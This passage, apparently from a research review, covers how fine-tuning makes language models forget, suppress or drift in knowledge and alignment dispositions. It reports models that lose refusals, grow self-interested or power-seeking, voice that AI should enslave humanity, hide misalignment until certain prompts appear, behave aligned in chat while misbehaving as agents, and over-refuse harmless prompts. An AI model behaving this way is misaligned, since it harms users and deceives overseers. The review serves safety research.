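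van der Veldt and colleagues classify protective methods according to whether they are compatible with drift. They count weight penalties as incompatible, along with methods that freeze part of the network or reserve it for one task. They expect replay, functional regularization and orthogonal projection to allow drift. In their view, replay can work in two ways: it may let later layers adjust as earlier ones change, or it may repair the damage that new learning does to old representations.

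Several experiments support this division. According to van der Veldt and colleagues, Kao and colleagues found that responses to old tasks stayed fairly stable when they penalised weight changes, but changed substantially, without a loss of performance, when they used replay. Van der Veldt and colleagues also cite Anthes and colleagues, who reported drift under functional regularization and orthogonal projection. Si and Qin's results for EWC, LwF and replay follow the same order.

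Anthes and colleagues kept the old readouts fixed even during replay. Any lasting change in the last hidden layer that did not affect the old outputs must therefore have been in the null space of those readouts. In ordinary replay the readout can change too, so the output could also stay stable because the readout adjusts to changes in the hidden layer.

The classification works better as a description of typical results than as a rule. If the readout ignores a hidden unit, that unit's incoming weights have an importance of zero, so EWC does not penalise drift in its responses. EWC rules out drift only when its penalty also holds weights that barely affect the old outputs, which can happen with a very large λ or a poor importance estimate. Kao and colleagues' own method is also hard to classify because it combines projection with a pull towards the old weights. The recurrent networks they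 trained with it kept very stable activity for old tasks, which suggests that the pull matters more for drift than the projection does.

Van der Veldt and colleagues see no obvious benefit of drift for retention, and regard it as a by-product of balancing old and new learning. They also consider whether it could help with another problem. Networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, and common remedies reset some weights towards random values or add noise, somewhat like the turnover of synapses in the brain. These remedies don't prevent forgetting by themselves, but van der Veldt and colleagues expect that combining them with replay would keep performance stable while the code continually changes. The resets would keep the network able to learn, and replay would preserve what it already knows.

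## Whether fine-tuned language models lose knowledge or stop using it

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at things it could do before. In image networks, linear probes showed that old representations can remain useful after the output has failed. A simpler test for a language model is to ask for the same thing in another way.

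*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) found that a different prompt could restore abilities a fine-tuned model seemed to have lost. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that the model has learned a mixture of tasks and wrongly infers which of them the prompt calls for. The distinction between stored and accessible memories is much older. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces it to psychology and mentions early neural networks that recovered forgotten associations while learning unrelated ones.

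### Facts that come back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave the phenomenon its current name in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They did so after a chat model that had stopped refusing harmful requests began refusing them again when trained on only ten examples. To study the phenomenon in a controlled setting, they invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They pretrained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about the same people. This second stage taught the model a format but no new facts. Finally, they trained the model on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered.

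Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. The researchers then briefly trained copies of the model from different points in training on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The training half did not contain the test answers, so a copy that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training still scored 96%. Almost all the drop in accuracy therefore occurred because the model had stopped using facts it still stored. This recovery required training on questions about tens of thousands of people, but on a separate benchmark of eight successive tasks, accuracy on an old task sometimes fell to zero and rebounded while the model trained on later tasks.

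Without protection, the model ended with 11.2% accuracy on the old questions. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects weights, raised this only to 13.5% in the better of two settings. Freezing the lowest layers raised it to 44.2%, and replaying 20% of the old questions raised it to 76.9%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the lowest layers, including the one that turns tokens into activity, matter most for matching a question to stored knowledge. In the image networks, restoring the upper layers had helped most. The tests differ, since one group froze layers during training and the other reset them afterwards, but where forgetting occurs evidently depends on the kind of network.

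Palit and colleagues worked out how training can hide facts that a model still stores. They trained a transformer on two groups of invented biographies, A and B, whose answers came from different sets. For example, the people in A might come from one set of cities and those in B from another. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's set. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. The later training included nothing from A, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse.

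Their explanation begins with the similar activity that similar questions evoke. A training step for one question also moves the representations of the others, and at first all the new examples push towards B's set of answers. To a first approximation, every old representation h therefore moves in the same way:

dh/dt = −α δ̄,

where α is the degree to which the questions share a pattern and δ̄ is the average error gradient of the new facts. Suppose an old question gives scores of 8 to Boston, the right answer, 5 to Denver and 4 to Lyon. If Lyon belongs to B's set and the shift adds 6 to every city in that set, the model answers "Lyon", with a score of 10. Boston still beats Denver, and subtracting the shift restores the right answer. When the researchers subtracted the average change in scores from their transformer's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

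In mouse hippocampus, the codes for two enclosures similarly shifted together, and a readout could still tell them apart. In the fine-tuned language model, the geometry is also preserved, but the shift lies in a direction that affects the readout. The network normalises its activity to a fixed length, so a large shared component leaves only small differences between facts. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared component interferes with them, so training shrinks it and the collapse reverses.

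In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, this recovery of old facts occurred when the new facts paired invented people with random answers, but not when they paired real products with their manufacturers. The difference may arise because the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, which keeps the shared shift useful. Removing the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in both cases, but somewhat reduced recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no such effect. The researchers tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

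### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Besides the reversible collapse, Palit and colleagues found a slow decline that affected each fact separately. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the speed and causes of such a loss in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial grammar whose structure they knew completely.

The grammar starts with one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols. It then replaces each of those in the same way, producing 16 tokens after four rounds. In the main experiment, every symbol had six possible pairs, which work like synonyms. No two symbols at the same level shared a pair, so one could always reconstruct the steps behind a valid sequence. After pretraining a transformer on this grammar, the researchers deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and continued training for up to ten million steps on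 sequences that used only the remaining pairs. They added no penalty for using a deleted pair.

Behaviour was measured by how often the model used a deleted rule. This was counted by having the model generate thousands of sequences and reconstructing the steps behind each. The rate started at about 50% because half of the rules had been deleted.

To measure representations, they took a sequence x made with kept rules and replaced one pair with a deleted synonym, which gives a second sequence Rx. They then compared the activity that the two sequences evoked just before the last token:

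q = (1/d) E[ ĥ(x)·ĥ(Rx) ].

Here d is the number of units, and ĥ is the activity after rescaling each unit to mean 0 and variance 1. A value near 1 means the network represents the deleted pair and its kept synonym similarly. For comparison, the researchers substituted a pair belonging to a different symbol.

The measure q compares two inputs at a single time, so it would stay the same if the whole code rotated. It therefore shows whether the network still treats the synonyms as equivalent. This is a weaker property than strict representational stability, which requires the representation of each input to stay the same over time. The researchers also fitted a linear probe to sequences with kept rules and tested it on sequences with deleted ones.

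The third measure was the error in predicting the last token in three families of test sequences.

| Family | Rules behind the context | Rules behind the last token | Prediction error during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept grammar | Kept | Kept | Fell to near the lowest possible value |
| Deleted grammar | Deleted | Deleted | Rose early and kept rising |
| Deleted grammar in context | Deleted, except those that also lead to the last token | Kept | Fell and stayed low, then rose much later |

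The last family of tests checks whether the model can still interpret rules it no longer uses, much as a person may understand a dialect without speaking it.

Deleted rules soon almost disappeared from the model's output, but q stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps. The error in the last family rose at about the same time as q fell. In the long period before q fell, the model had stopped using the deleted rules but could still interpret them.

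Prompting did not bring the behaviour back. Given the first half of a sequence that used deleted rules, the model completed it almost entirely with kept rules. Most completions fitted the first half, which shows that the model had interpreted it correctly, but much later in fine-tuning many no longer did. Kotha and colleagues' success with prompts therefore doesn't extend to every suppressed behaviour, and a model may still have the relevant representations even if a new prompt doesn't restore the behaviour.

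### Steady gradients and accumulated noise

Luo and colleagues attribute the fast change to a steady gradient. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow a given context, and the first training step is proportional to that change. For a rule at level ℓ, counted upwards from the tokens, the change is roughly proportional to 1/k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol. The time to suppress the rule should then be proportional to k^(ℓ/2). When k is 3, k^(ℓ/2) is about 1.7 at the lowest level and 9 at the highest, so suppression should take about five times as long at the highest level.

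The measured times fit this pattern. However, the derivation treats the model as a linear readout of fixed features, which is justified only for the lowest level. A linearised copy of the transformer matched the real one at that level but was too slow at the others. So even this quick suppression must involve some change in features, and the researchers do not explain why the formula works for higher levels.

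They attribute the slow change to noise. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, so even when the average gradient has no effect on the deleted rules, individual steps still disturb their representations. The optimiser, Adam, rescales its steps so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if all its steps go the same way, but only about η√t if their directions are random. Moving a distance D therefore takes

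D/η steps with a steady gradient, and (D/η)² steps with noise.

For example, at a learning rate of 0.0001, it takes 100 steps in the same direction or 10,000 steps in random directions to move a weight by 0.01. At a tenth of that rate, it takes 1,000 or 1,000,000 steps, respectively.

To test this, Luo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The time until suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the representations decayed was inversely proportional to its square. The distance of the weights from their pretrained values eventually grew with the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk.

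Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning degrades the representations of the deleted rules by continuing to make those rules less probable long after they have disappeared from the output. To test this, the researchers changed the training objective to ignore any wrong token whose score was more than 8 below the highest, which makes it less than 1/2,900 as likely as the top token. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate, but their representations decayed just as before. Together with the effect of the learning rate, this is strong evidence that noise causes the decay.

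In Pashakhanloo's model of drift, the relevant inputs keep appearing and training corrects any damage, so noise from learning only moves a code among equally good solutions. The deleted rules no longer appear, so training doesn't correct the damage to them. The result is better described as representation forgetting than as representational drift, the term Luo and colleagues use, because the model also loses the ability to interpret those rules.

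### Anchoring the weights

If random movement of the weights causes the decay, holding the weights in place should prevent it. Luo and colleagues tested this by moving every weight slightly back towards its pretrained value θ₀ at each step:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ),

where λ is the strength of the pull. With a strong enough pull, the weights stopped moving away, and the linear probe could identify symbols behind deleted rules almost perfectly throughout training. A weaker pull only delayed the loss.

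But the model stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly with the pull as without it. Even with the strongest pull, it used them only slightly more at the end than without it. Suppressing the rules takes only a small change in the weights, which the gradient can maintain against the pull. Anchoring the weights preserved the model's ability to interpret the deleted rules but not its tendency to use them.

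A much stronger pull would eventually preserve both, because the model could hardly learn anything. The new data contain only kept rules, so a model that matches them perfectly has to stop producing the others in the same contexts, whatever anchor is used. Keeping the old behaviour would require examples of it in the training data, or an objective that rewards it.

Weight decay had the opposite effect on the representations. It applies the same pull toward zero instead of θ₀, so it moves the weights away from their pretrained values over about 1/(ηλ) steps, or 100,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a λ of 0.1. When this time was shorter than the time noise needed to degrade the representations, they decayed earlier, but suppression was again unaffected.

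### Relearning, languages and code

Luo and colleagues also measured what remained by retraining the model on the full grammar and counting the steps until it again used deleted rules at least 45% of the time. When retraining began after suppression but before the representations had decayed, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. After the decay, it relearned only the top-level rules faster.

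However, slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge was erased. Relearning began to take longer while the probe was still almost perfect, because the model gave the deleted rules ever lower probability and needed more steps to reverse this. At the lowest level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch. These results come from a single run.

A similar sequence occurred in a small transformer with 34 million parameters. The researchers pretrained it on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before step 100. To test its representations, they compared its activity on a French sentence with its activity on the same words in shuffled order. The two became much more alike only after about step 100, which suggests that the model was then losing its ability to represent the sentence's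 meaning.

Two further tests support this reading. Until then, the model could use a French passage to predict the English sentence that followed, but by the end of fine-tuning the passage hardly helped. Retraining restored French almost immediately if it began by step 100, but if it began at step 1,000 or later, it took nearly as long as teaching French to a model trained only on English. Fine-tuning on French alone had the corresponding effect on English, and results were similar for English and Turkish, despite their very different syntax. However, the learning-rate test was done only with the grammar, so it remains uncertain whether noise also causes the loss of a natural language.

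The evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on Python programs that used only one style of indentation or one way of formatting text. They found a similar separation between suppression and decay only "in limited cases". Their main experiments also test only fine-tuning that narrows what a model already does. When they replaced some of the grammar's rules with new ones, the model had to relearn parts of the structure, and they left a full analysis of this case for later work.

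### Which changes predict forgetting

The grammar shows that one model can keep its representations and lose a behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues compared many fine-tuned models to find which kind of change best predicts how much each has forgotten. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model could learn mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools about equally well by either method, but reinforcement learning lowered its scores on unrelated benchmarks much less. Supervised fine-tuning on science questions showed the same trade-off between learning and forgetting in models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

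The researchers compared possible predictors of forgetting in a much smaller network, which they could train fully and under many different settings. The network first learned to classify clothing and to judge whether handwritten digits were odd or even. They then trained it only on the digits and measured forgetting as its loss of accuracy on clothing. For each kind of change, they fitted a quadratic curve that predicted forgetting from the size of the change. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve explains.

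| Change from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| Outputs: KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| Outputs: KL divergence, reverse order | 0.93 |
| Outputs: total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weights: Fisher-weighted distance | 0.58 |
| Weights: spectral norm (the largest stretch a weight change produces) | 0.58 |
| Outputs: root of the summed squared differences in probability | 0.56 |
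| Activity: root of the summed squared changes | 0.55 |
| Activity: sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
| Weights: sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

The output measures all used inputs from the new task. KL divergence was by far the best predictor, but another output measure, the squared difference in probabilities, did no better than the better weight measures. The Fisher-weighted distance did poorly even though it used inputs from the old task, which fits its known failures for large steps. For the language models, KL divergence had an R² of 0.71, but the researchers did not report the whole comparison.

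The digit task also shows how two equally accurate networks can differ in their KL divergence from the original network. The task counts any even label as correct for an even digit. If the original network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 20%, a network trained to call every even digit "0" might give that label 96% and the other four 1% each. Its answers are still correct, but its KL divergence is 2.1. A network that keeps the original probabilities is just as accurate and has a divergence of zero.

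The digit task allowed more than one correct labelling, so Shenfeld and colleagues could test whether the training method itself affected forgetting. They calculated the correct labelling closest to the original network's outputs and used it for supervised fine-tuning, which caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A network trained to imitate one trained by reinforcement learning also retained about as much as the network it imitated. Forgetting in the digit task therefore depended on the output distribution that training aimed for, not on the algorithm used to reach it.

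### How a measure on new inputs can predict old losses

A KL divergence measured on new inputs can indirectly indicate how much a model's outputs on old inputs have changed, because both depend on the same weights. A small weight change Δθ changes the outputs by about J_newΔθ on the new task and J_oldΔθ on the old one. If the tasks use many of the same weights in similar ways, a step with a large effect on one will usually have a large effect on the other. Shenfeld and colleagues found evidence of this in the digit network, where the training steps that changed the new outputs most also tended to point in directions that raised the error on clothing. They acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the mechanism.

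The prediction should fail where the tasks don't overlap in this way. In the small linear network, one weight change left the output for (1, 0) unchanged but reversed the output for (0, 1). If (1, 0) were the new task and (0, 1) the old one, the KL divergence would be zero even though performance on the old task was ruined. Conversely, a new task could require very different outputs without affecting anything the old one needs. Slow noise is another likely exception. When Luo and colleagues stopped the pressure on suppressed tokens, the use of deleted rules levelled off while the representations kept decaying. A KL divergence measured on the fine-tuning sequences would probably have levelled off too, and failed to reflect the later loss.

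Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship in language models. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52 (R² = 0.27 for a linear fit). After training on general-knowledge questions, one version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a divergence of 48.4 and lost an average of 28.9 points on other tasks. Another version had a smaller divergence, 39.3, but lost more, 34.6 points. They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the mismatch could be measurement error, but the rule clearly doesn't hold as well in general as it did in the digit network, where the fit was nearly perfect.

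Measuring the change on old inputs avoids the problem, if those inputs are available. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on earlier data, and reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces it. Some forgetting remains even with replay, because the model's limited capacity sets a lower bound. Shenfeld and colleagues measured change on the new task instead, because a large model has too many earlier abilities to test.

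### Training on the model's own answers

Chen and colleagues agree with Shenfeld and colleagues that models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a larger model's answers to general-knowledge questions, it gained 11.1 points on those questions and lost an average of 38.5 on other tasks. With reinforcement learning, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing.

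Both groups attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself produces during training. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs, but removing this penalty had little effect in most of Chen and colleagues' tests. A simpler algorithm, which omits the usual comparison between answers to the same question, learned less but forgot a similarly small amount. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training only on the model's correct answers also worked, so the model does not need to learn from its mistakes.

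On-policy training limits how far a model's outputs move because the model can only reinforce answers it already gives with some probability. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting where answers are either right or wrong, on-policy training leads to the correct output distribution closest to the original one. The proof relies on assumptions about the set of possible models that neural networks don't generally satisfy. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with bell curves, on-policy training forgot less when the model had separate curves for old and new knowledge, but slightly more when a single curve had to cover both. It also began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

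Chen and colleagues also had the original model answer each question five times, then trained it on the correct answers, which caused severe forgetting. The choice of target alone does not easily explain this result, because correct answers sampled from the original model follow the distribution that should require the least change. A likely reason is that repeated training on a few fixed answers teaches their particular wording instead of the whole range of answers the model might give. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting and took much less computation than generating them at every step.

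These comparisons don't show how much of the lost performance came from models keeping knowledge but no longer using it. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after fine-tuning, using a version of CKA based only on each paragraph's nearest neighbours. Similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, at about the same accuracy on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning clearly changed the representations more, but a low similarity score does not mean that information has been lost. Zheng and colleagues' recovery test, with models trained on some of the old questions and tested on the rest, would give a more direct answer.

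## Whether fine-tuned language models keep their behavioural dispositions

A suppressed disposition can return as easily as a suppressed fact. Zheng and colleagues' chat model needed only ten examples to start refusing harmful requests again. But until someone notices the problem and retrains it, such a model answers dangerous requests even though its representations are intact.

Dispositions are also harder to test, because they cover situations outside any test set. Suppose a model refuses all 400 dangerous requests in a test. If users' requests came at random from the same source, one could be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than about 0.75% of them. The test gives no such limit for other kinds of request. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways too.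 Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks on its own as an agent.

### Fifteen tendencies after training on mathematics and code

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues measured how ordinary fine-tuning affects 15 aspects of alignment, including refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal), not inventing facts, not agreeing with users against the evidence, and accepting correction or shutdown. They took four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had already trained them to behave well, and trained them further on mathematics or programming. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer.

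Testing four models on 15 measures gives 60 comparisons. Scores moved up or down by an average of 4.96 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.53 after reinforcement learning. The researchers counted a score as unchanged only if they could show statistically that it had moved by less than five points. By this standard, supervised fine-tuning shifted 18 of the 60 scores and left 32 unchanged, while 10 were inconclusive. Reinforcement learning shifted 3 and left 47 unchanged. All three shifts were in the largest Llama model, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but invented more facts.

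Supervised fine-tuning improved 28 measures and worsened 30, with the largest effects on safety and on controllability, which covers tendencies such as accepting correction and seeking power. The finer scores that make up the 15 measures changed even more, by 8.76 points on average, and one fell by 67.6. Most of the controllability scores come from questions with two possible answers, so they measure which answer a model prefers rather than what it would do. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models' self-reported traits often fail to predict their behaviour.

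Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting in general, but Elcock and colleagues' comparison was not quite even. Reinforcement learning took fewer training steps, and its learning rate was a quarter of the other method's for mathematics and half for programming. It also included a small KL penalty, though Chen and colleagues found that removing such a penalty usually mattered little. Elcock and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and data only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

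Stopping supervised fine-tuning early would not have avoided the problem. One Qwen model's instruction-following score had already fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint and ended 11.8 points down. Other measures, such as the tendency to agree with users, became worse early in training and then partly recovered.

The reasoning in mathematical training data may weaken refusals. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuned eight open models on three sets of mathematics problems. Compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of about five points after training on multi-step word problems, and by about one point after training on the other two sets. Compliance hardly changed when the researchers trained the models only to copy text from the same questions, so exposure to mathematical language does not explain the effect. Results varied widely between models,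 from almost no change to a rise of 14 points after training on the word problems.

### Anchoring a model's outputs

Elcock and colleagues also tried to limit the changes by adding a penalty to supervised fine-tuning:

L(θ) = L_SFT(θ) + β E[ KL(π‖π₀) ].

Here L_SFT is the usual error on the training answers, π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is functional regularization on the new task's inputs, as in Learning without Forgetting. The table gives results on 112 of the finer scores for two models of about 3 billion parameters, each trained on mathematics and on programming.

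| β | Scores that shifted | Scores shown to be unchanged | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 33 | 4.68 points |
| 0.05 | 33 | 30 | 4.26 points |
| 0.10 | 27 | 35 | 3.80 points |
| 0.50 | 13 | 46 | 2.29 points |

The penalty applied only to outputs on mathematics and programming problems, yet the strongest version halved the average change in unrelated behaviour. Holding outputs steady on one kind of input evidently limited changes to the weights that other behaviour depends on. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a case study of training a model to be less toxic, offers a possible reason. It conjectures that a KL penalty keeps weight changes small and spreads them over all the layers. The protection was only partial, and the researchers who tested the penalty conclude that even the penalised models kept their alignment less well than models trained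 with reinforcement learning.

A KL penalty also counteracts good changes as well as bad ones, so it preserves the original model's dispositions, including its faults. If fine-tuning made a model less willing to refuse harmful requests and also less inclined to flatter its users, a strong penalty would tend to undo both changes. Elcock and colleagues observed that the penalty undid some of the improvements.

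### How small a change a test can detect

Kaplan tested the drift-detecting instrument on two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, to find out how small a shift can be distinguished from noise. The instrument has 30 questions, with six paraphrases each, for each of two dispositions, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight. A self-interest question, for example, tests whether the model declines resources or access that its task does not need. A third set contains 35 harmful requests. Another language model classifies the answers.

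To produce drift of a known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan always compared them with a model trained on the same questions with only correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points, although Kaplan had not planned this comparison in advance.

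For the null test, each of 40 model versions answered every question twice. On self-interest, the difference between the two sets of answers averaged 0.6 points across versions, though individual differences were typically about 3 points in either direction. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and only 2–16% from the classifier, so asking more questions would reduce it more than using a better classifier.

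Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. When the test finds no change, this minimum is a limit on how large a change it could have missed. For self-interest, the minimum was about 3 points for Qwen when the model reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. Halving the minimum would take 120 questions instead of 30, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

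An overall score can change little even when one disposition changes a lot. If one of seven equally weighted scores falls by 14 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 2, and an improvement elsewhere could cancel even that. In a preliminary run with seven dispositions, training on harmful advice changed Qwen's overall score by −2.6 points (confidence interval −8.2 to +2.4), but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Selecting the largest of several changes tends to exaggerate it, so Kaplan wrote new self-interest questions for the main experiment. The score fell by 12 points on these questions.

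Even this result depended on how Qwen was run. The table gives the change in the percentage of aligned answers on self-interest, compared with training on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

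The two rows for Qwen come from the same weights. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, the model was 30 points less aligned without reasoning, but a test with reasoning switched on would not have detected this. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model was not reasoning selfishly and then answering politely. Kaplan suggests that training on answers without reasoning may mainly have changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning allows its original safety training to take effect.

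Reasoning does not always protect a disposition. When Yan and colleagues switched reasoning on in four Qwen3 models, the models complied with a larger share of harmful requests. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 7.6% to 23.1%. These were earlier models that had not been fine-tuned on harmful advice, and Yan and colleagues tested refusals rather than self-interest, so the two results can both be right. A developer who wants to know whether a disposition has survived fine-tuning has to test the model with reasoning on and with it off.

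### Broad change from narrow training

Kaplan's models became more self-interested after training on medical advice. Researchers call this kind of spread to unrelated behaviour "emergent misalignment". Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, including the claim that AI should enslave humanity. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the models apparently generalise from something about the intention behind the code rather than from the code itself.

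*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a few directions in a model's activity that exist before fine-tuning and are common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. When the researchers removed activity in these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding such activity to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. On this account, narrow training makes the model act out a character it could already represent, which resembles the explanation of forgetting in which a fine-tuned model wrongly infers which task it faces. Removing the same directions from the weight updates changed almost nothing, so constraints on weights and on activity can have very different effects even along the same directions.

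According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but researchers still dispute its cause and how to measure it. Identical answers can get substantially different scores from different judges or under different thresholds, and the usual test does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one. Rates of misaligned answers are also often tiny. Kaplan cites a test of nine open models in which fine-tuning on insecure code raised the rate from 0.07% to 0.68%, and calculates that reliably distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

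Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but cast doubt on reports that a little good training quickly reverses it. Most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length. A model can also seem to have recovered when it has not. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless training, or mixing in harmless data, hid the misalignment from general tests, but the misalignment still appeared when prompts resembled the original training data.

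KL penalties help here too, but the protection may not last. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) cites work in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misalignment appeared after a small amount of further training without the penalty. The penalty had kept the model's behaviour close to the original, but had not given it the robustness to later training that a sequential learner needs.

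Narrow training can also improve a model's behaviour in areas the training didn't cover. Merzouk and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with just 66 statements from personality tests, such as "I insult people". During training, they altered the model's internal activity to push it towards agreeing, so that it learned to disagree despite the push. None of the statements mentioned dangerous requests, but the success rate of such requests fell to nearly zero, with or without a jailbreak. Some of this drop was extra caution, as the model also refused 66% of a set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, up from 53%.

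### Why representations follow behaviour here but outlasted it in the grammar

To see whether changes in behaviour had a counterpart inside the models, Elcock and colleagues chose seven concepts, such as refusal and power-seeking. For each one they assembled contrasting examples, for instance a power-seeking choice and a neutral one, and recorded the activity that each example evoked at its last token. They then compared the average activity of the two groups, μ₊ and μ₋, before and after fine-tuning:

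separation ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before.

In a Qwen model trained on mathematics with a weak KL penalty, the distance between the group averages for refusal shrank to 0.87 times its original value. A stronger penalty raised this ratio to 0.92. Supervised fine-tuning moved the group averages closer together for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning mostly left them as far apart as before.

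Changes in separation correlated with changes in behaviour. The absolute correlation was 0.57 for the tendency to coordinate with other AI systems, 0.81 for refusal and 0.95 for power-seeking. Some correlations were negative, which may only reflect the direction in which a concept or test was scored. The figures come from several checkpoints of the same training runs. These checkpoints are not independent, so the reported intervals are probably too narrow.

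This need not conflict with Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments, in which behaviour disappeared long before the representations decayed, because a smaller separation doesn't mean that information has been lost. Suppose that refusal examples lie close to +1 on some axis and compliance examples close to −1, all within 0.1 of their group's average. If fine-tuning moves the groups to +0.87 and −0.87, a fresh linear probe can still separate them perfectly. But a readout that produces a refusal only when the activity exceeds 0.88 will now miss most of the cases it used to catch. This is suppression rather than representation forgetting, even though the separation changed together with the behaviour.

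The two measures also differ in that Luo and colleagues tested whether the model still interpreted its input correctly, while most of Elcock and colleagues' concepts concern a choice between two ways of behaving. Such concepts are closer to the output and should be expected to change with it. Yan and colleagues found both kinds of representation in one small Qwen model. Its activity clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not it reasoned first. But while it was reasoning, its activity for requests it went on to refuse overlapped with its activity for those it answered. The model could therefore represent a request as harmful without that determining whether it refused.

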